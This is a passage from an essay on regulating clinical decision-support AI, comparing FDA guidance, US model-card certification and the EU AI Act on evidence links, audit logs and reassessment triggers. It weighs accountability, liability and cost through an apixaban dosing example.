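Two of the FDA's examples show how software can fail. One product suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails because clinicians cannot tell which information from the record it considered, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which variables influenced the recommendation. The other product ranks treatments for depression by their results in published studies. It identifies the patient data it uses but does not provide the full study reports or point out which studies most closely match the patient, so a clinician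 has no good way to judge whether the evidence applies.

Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. US law therefore does not require evidence links, but it regulates developers more lightly if they explain their software's recommendations. The guidance is also nonbinding, so developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

Software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the evidence. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device even if it clearly displays the basis for each alert. The exemption can cover software that estimates the long-term risk of a heart attack, but not software that predicts one within 24 hours.

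This affects reassessment triggers too. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a reminder to repeat a diabetes test, based on the date of the last one. A reminder to review the apixaban dose on the patient's 80th birthday looks similar, but a trigger that warned of a life-threatening bleed would probably count as a device function. A supplier might therefore leave out the most urgent triggers to avoid regulation.

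A weakness of the exemption is that it depends on whether developers intend and enable clinicians to check the software, not on whether clinicians do. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing, but the trials in which clinicians followed wrong advice suggest that access to the evidence is often not enough.

### US certification: information about the tool, not the patient

A separate US programme certifies health record software. Developers have had to comply with its transparency rules for decision support since 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that they must provide a "model card" for predictive tools supplied with certified software. The card covers the tool's intended use, target patients,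 known risks, training data and external validation.

A model card can help a hospital decide whether to buy a tool. But the card is the same for every patient, so it cannot show that the tool used an old creatinine result for one of them.

ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, has proposed eliminating the model card requirement. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* would revise seven of the programme's 60 certification criteria, including the one that requires model cards, and remove another 34. The office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. A hospital that relies on model cards should check whether a final rule has removed them, and could require the same disclosures in its purchase contracts.

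Supporters of traceability should also answer the complaint about clinical utility. Their proposal would give clinicians more specific information than a model card does, but they also have no trial showing that patients benefit.

### The EU AI Act: logs and human oversight

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, and medical software can qualify in two ways. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, including medical devices that need an independent safety assessment. EU device law generally requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so most clinical decision support falls under Annex I. Annex III lists specific uses, including the triage of emergency patients.

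Manufacturers wanted to follow device law alone, but on 7 May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to keep medical devices under the AI Act's high-risk rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* describes the agreement as settling the question. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) objected that industrial AI had received an exemption but medical technology had not.

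The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices.

| Article | Main duty | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Build the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Supplier |
| Article 13 | Make the system clear enough for users to interpret its output | Supplier |
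| Article 14 | Enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias | Supplier |
| Article 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Supplier |
| Article 26 | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, report serious incidents, and keep logs for at least six months | Hospital or other user |
| Article 86 | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision to an affected person who asks | Hospital or other user, for most Annex III systems only |

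Several exceptions could delay or weaken these duties for medical devices:

- A system already on the market before the start date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The supplier can go on selling further units of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where device law already gives equal protection and can replace parts of the AI Act. This could narrow Articles 12, 13, 14 and 19, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26.
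- A separate proposal of December 2025, described in LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), would move medical devices to a different section of Annex I. Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in that section.

The Act is also vague about what a medical log should contain. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 12 requires logs to record at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for medical systems, whose logs must help to identify risks and support monitoring. The article does not specify whether those logs have to include the patient's creatinine or the version of a drug label.

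Technical standards could supply these details. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems was ready, the one on suppliers' quality management. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and model versions would still not be enough, because many failures arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the apixaban case, such a log could include the recommendation but omit who had agreed to review it on the patient's birthday.

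Six months is also too short for many medical errors. The woman on apixaban had her bleed seven months after the prescription, so a hospital that deleted logs after six months would have lost the original recommendation. Articles 19 and 26 do require a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so a regulator could demand longer, but hospitals have to work out what period is appropriate.

Article 86 of the Act gives patients only a limited right to an explanation. It would not cover the apixaban recommendation, because drug dosing is not on the Annex III list. It could cover an emergency triage decision that the patient considers harmful, but it is unclear when that right would start, because the article belongs to a chapter that already applies, while the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

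Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires awareness of the bias, not a measured reduction in errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of that choice. A supplier might be able to cite an on-screen warning as evidence that it had met the duty, even if doctors kept accepting wrong doses as often as before.

Set against the four parts of the proposal, the rules look like this.

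| Part | FDA guidance | US model card | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence links | Basis of the recommendation, as a condition of exemption | Information about the tool only | No explicit duty |
| Stated uncertainty | Missing or unexpected data, but no probability | Known risks of the tool only | No explicit duty for a single recommendation |
| Reassessment triggers | None | None | None |
| Audit record | None | None | Automatic logs, contents largely unspecified |

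Article 26 is the closest the AI Act comes to a reassessment trigger. It requires a hospital to suspend a system that it has reason to consider a risk. This protects patients from a faulty system, but not from a recommendation that was right when it was made and has since become wrong.

### The accountability argument

The main argument for going further is about accountability. It has five premises:

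1. People who make decisions about patients must be able to answer for them.
2. To answer for a decision, they must be able to reconstruct what was known, what they concluded and what they left open.
3. They can reconstruct this only if someone recorded it at the time.
4. Reconstruction allows people to find errors, assign responsibility for them and correct them.
5. The gain is greater than the cost.

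If all five premises hold, regulators should require the records. The first three concern what doctors and hospitals owe to patients, while the last two are claims about consequences and need evidence. Someone could accept the whole argument for high-risk drugs but reject the last premise for vaccination reminders.

### Who has to answer when several people share a decision

The first premise is hard to dispute when one doctor decides alone. With AI, however, a supplier trains the model, a hospital chooses its settings, and a doctor accepts its advice. None of them controls the whole decision, so each can plausibly blame the others.

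The best reply is to divide responsibility among the doctor, the supplier and the hospital. A doctor can answer for accepting a dose without checking an old result, but not for a fault in the model's training. The supplier has to answer for that fault, and the hospital has to answer for sending reassessment triggers to a doctor who had left. This makes the premise more demanding, because a record of only the doctor's actions would let the supplier and the hospital avoid answering for theirs.

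Surveys suggest that people want to be able to check AI. In a Romanian survey of stakeholders, 87.8% would not trust a system whose reasoning they could not verify, and most prescribers in the survey by LaRocco and colleagues wanted a clinician to take over low-confidence cases. But the OpenEvidence interviews suggest that doctors rarely check when they can. They may still value being able to check, or they may overstate how much it matters to them.

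The answer also depends on what people would have to give up. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, asked two citizens' juries in England to choose between a more accurate system and one that could explain its decisions. The jurors favoured accuracy for medical decisions, but gave explanations at least as much weight for decisions such as recruitment. The Romanian question did not include that choice, so the large majority who favoured verifiable reasoning would not necessarily accept a less accurate system to get it.

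A hospital can keep a highly accurate model and still provide evidence links by storing the model's inputs. It faces a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity only if a rule requires that people be able to follow the model's internal reasoning.

### Whether validation is enough

The philosopher Alex John London challenged the second premise in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium helps people with bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that the priority should be to test carefully whether a system is accurate and reliable for a defined task. If a model passes such tests, refusing to use it because nobody can explain it could lead to preventable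 deaths.

This is a strong argument against requiring an explanation of how a model works, but it does not remove the need to know what happened to a particular patient. A doctor who cannot explain lithium's mechanism still records the dose, the reason for it and the patient's blood levels. If the patient becomes ill, the record can show that a pharmacist dispensed the wrong tablets.

Validation gives a system's error rate but cannot identify which recommendations are wrong. If a system is right in 99% of 10,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong, and a reviewer needs the individual records to find them. London's own standard also requires some tracing, because a test on adults is poor evidence about a child. A hospital that relies on validation therefore has to know which patients' data entered the system.

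Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a different objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that methods for explaining single outputs are unreliable and can give clinicians false confidence. A heat map may highlight part of a lung on an X-ray without showing whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same area. Clinicians then tend to assume the interpretation they already favour. Ghassemi and colleagues would keep such methods for developers looking for general faults and rely on thorough validation to protect patients.

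The Michigan trial supports them, since image-based explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. Their objection applies less to a link to a laboratory result, because a clinician can check a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL against the laboratory report. A heat map approximates what influenced the model, and the clinician has no independent record to compare it with.

A rule therefore needs to separate three things that people often call "explanation".

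| What the rule could require | Apixaban example | Can a reviewer verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the inputs | The system received a weight of 58 kg | Yes, by comparing the stored input with the chart |
| Justifying the advice | She meets one of the label's three criteria, so 5 mg is the labelled dose | Yes, by applying the label |
| Explaining the model | Her weight is what led the model to output 5 mg | Only partly, by changing the input and running the model again |

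The first two are enough to find many errors, and neither London nor Ghassemi and colleagues give a good reason to oppose them. The third is much harder to provide, and legally requiring it would encourage suppliers to generate convincing text that may not reflect the model's reasons. The objection also applies to evidence links if the screen presents them as the model's reasons. A rule could avoid this by requiring suppliers to label links as evidence offered for a recommendation, unless tests have shown that the evidence influenced it.

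London's approach is better for scores computed from hundreds of weak signals, because these scores cannot be justified case by case. A rule could instead require a link to a study of the score's accuracy.

### Records in court

The notes doctors already write would not contain the model's version, its prompt or the warnings on the screen. This is a reply to anyone who accepts that reconstruction matters but thinks those notes are enough, and so doubts the third premise's claim that new records are needed.

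A more serious objection is that people act differently when they know a record may be used against them. A department can discuss its mistakes openly at a morbidity and mortality conference partly because many US states keep such reviews confidential. That protection generally does not cover the ordinary patient record. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), a New York court ordered a hospital to hand over a record's audit trail, which could show who had opened the record and when. Doctors who expect such disclosure may write fewer candid comments about their doubts, leaving reviewers without information they need.

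Software can avoid part of the problem by automatically storing the patient's data, the output and what the screen showed, without asking the doctor to write anything. A doctor can still click through a page of evidence just to show that they opened it, so a click is weak proof of attention. Lawmakers could also protect comments written for a safety review while leaving the factual log open to courts.

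Records can help an injured patient as well. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep good logs even where the AI Act is vague about what they must contain.

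A record can help or harm the doctor, depending on what it contains. If the apixaban log shows that the system never sent the birthday trigger, Dr Adams is protected from an accusation that she ignored it. If it shows that she opened the message and didn't respond, it is evidence against her. A rule that required logging how doctors handled messages, but not whether the system sent them, would be unfair to doctors.

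### The moral crumple zone

This unfairness is the main threat to the fourth premise. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to fly by hand after the autopilot disconnected.

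A doctor who approves AI recommendations all day is in a similar position. The audit record may include her name, the time and her click on "accept", but not the supplier's decision to hide the date of the creatinine result or the hospital's decision to give her 25 alerts a day. A reviewer who finds only her name in the log is likely to blame her.

The FDA's exemption could add to the problem. It frees a supplier from device regulation because a clinician can review the basis of the advice. If the advice harms someone, the supplier can argue that the clinician was able to review it and should have noticed the error. Evidence that clinicians often miss wrong advice weakens this argument, but a court may still accept it.

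Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the concern is realistic. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues told participants about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it. This is partly reasonable, since the radiologist had ignored a correct warning, but jurors may not know how many false warnings the same radiologist had to dismiss.

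The law could also push doctors toward accepting advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked US adults to judge physicians in similar scenarios. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, they did not judge physicians more favourably for rejecting the advice.

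Some record-keeping designs would strengthen that pressure. Under the proposal by Zheng and colleagues, a doctor must give a signed reason for every override but write nothing when accepting the advice. If overriding takes much longer than accepting, a busy doctor has a reason to accept. A fairer rule would keep the reason short and also review a sample of accepted recommendations.

The reply to Elish is therefore to record more about the supplier and the hospital rather than less about the doctor. The log should include what the screen displayed, who chose its settings, how many alerts the doctor received that day and whether anyone had reported the same fault before. Most of the possible findings in the apixaban audit suggest a cause other than the doctor, but without a record the hospital might have blamed the doctor.

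However, finding an error does not ensure that anyone corrects it, as the weak evidence for morbidity and mortality conferences suggests. Someone has to search the audit records for other affected patients and have the authority to act on the results, so a rule that only requires storing the records would only partly satisfy the fourth premise.

### Whether the gain exceeds the cost

Storage and computing time are cheap, so the larger burden is on clinicians' time. Requiring traceability could also encourage defensive medicine, meaning tests and treatments that protect the doctor from a lawsuit more than they help the patient. If every recommendation listed its uncertain inputs, a doctor might repeat every old blood test in case a lawyer later asked why she had not.

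A simple calculation shows when a requirement is worthwhile. It saves more than it costs if

*p* × *d* × *h* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that a recommendation contains a harmful error, *d* is the share of those errors that the requirement prevents, *h* is the cost of the harm from one error and *c* is the cost of the requirement per recommendation.

In this invented example, a rule leads doctors to spend 30 seconds on the evidence for each recommendation, at $4 a minute.

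| | Drug dose | Routine reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful error (*p*) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Share of errors prevented (*d*) | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of harm from one error (*h*) | $30,000 | $100 |
| Gain per recommendation | $7.50 | $0.025 |
| Cost per recommendation (*c*) | $2.00 | $2.00 |

The rule is worthwhile for the drug dose but not for the reminder. For the dose, it would break even if it prevented 1.3% of the errors, which sounds easy to achieve. But the trials of clinician checking did not measure *d* for evidence links. It could be close to zero if doctors do not open the links, or negative if the links make doctors trust wrong advice more.

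Automatic logging is easier to justify than a duty to display or read more evidence, because it does not take up the doctor's attention. Suppose logging costs one cent per recommendation and prevents only 1% of errors, by helping the hospital find faults that would otherwise recur. The gain is $1.50 for the drug dose and half a cent for the reminder.

The calculation omits a patient's interest in learning why they came to harm, which is important in itself under the first premise. It also omits the fixed cost of building a compliant system, which is easier for a large supplier to bear. The AI Act partly allows for this by letting smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

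The effect on defensive medicine is harder to estimate. A trigger with an exact threshold may reduce it, because the doctor can point to an agreed rule for when a test is necessary. A long list of vague warnings would make it worse. Requiring suppliers to list every uncertainty could easily produce such a list, so the FDA's advice to put the most decision-relevant information first and avoid overload is sensible.

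### Scaling the requirement to the risk

Existing rules already depend on risk. The FDA considers the type of data and the urgency of the decision, while the EU relies mainly on the product's class and use. Neither specifies which of the four parts a recommendation should include. A requirement scaled to the harm an error could cause and the time available to catch it might look like this.

| Type of output | What the clinician sees | What the hospital stores | Main protection |
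|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reminder or reference information | Source and its date | Basic log | An up-to-date source |
| Non-urgent diagnosis or treatment | Links to patient and medical evidence; missing or old data; triggers | Full audit record | A clinician's check before acting |
| Urgent alarm | The main finding behind the alarm | Full audit record | Validation and monitoring |
| Action that an agent takes without approval | A notice of what it did and how to reverse it | Full audit record of every step | Limits on what the agent may do |

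An urgent alarm shows less evidence on the screen than a non-urgent recommendation, even though a mistake may be more dangerous, because a doctor treating sepsis cannot read five sources before acting. London's case for validation is strongest in such urgent cases, where the full record is useful mainly to the people who review the alarm afterwards.

Classifying by type of output ignores differences between patients. A standard dose of apixaban is a routine matter for a healthy man of 65 but a close decision for the woman who is about to turn 80. This kind of classification would also give suppliers a reason to call their products "reference information". A regulator could reduce both problems by basing the category on the worst harm that a wrong output could plausibly cause, and by letting software move individual patients up a level when they are close to a threshold.

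Reassessment triggers are the hardest part to put into law. A general duty to "state when to reconsider" would probably produce phrases such as "monitor closely", which would satisfy a checklist without helping anyone. A narrower rule is possible where an official label contains an exact threshold and the software already has the data. If the labelled dose will change on a predictable date, the supplier would have to calculate that date, and the hospital would have to name someone to review the prescription before then. For the woman on apixaban, that would mean one calculation on the day of the prescription and one appointment four months later.
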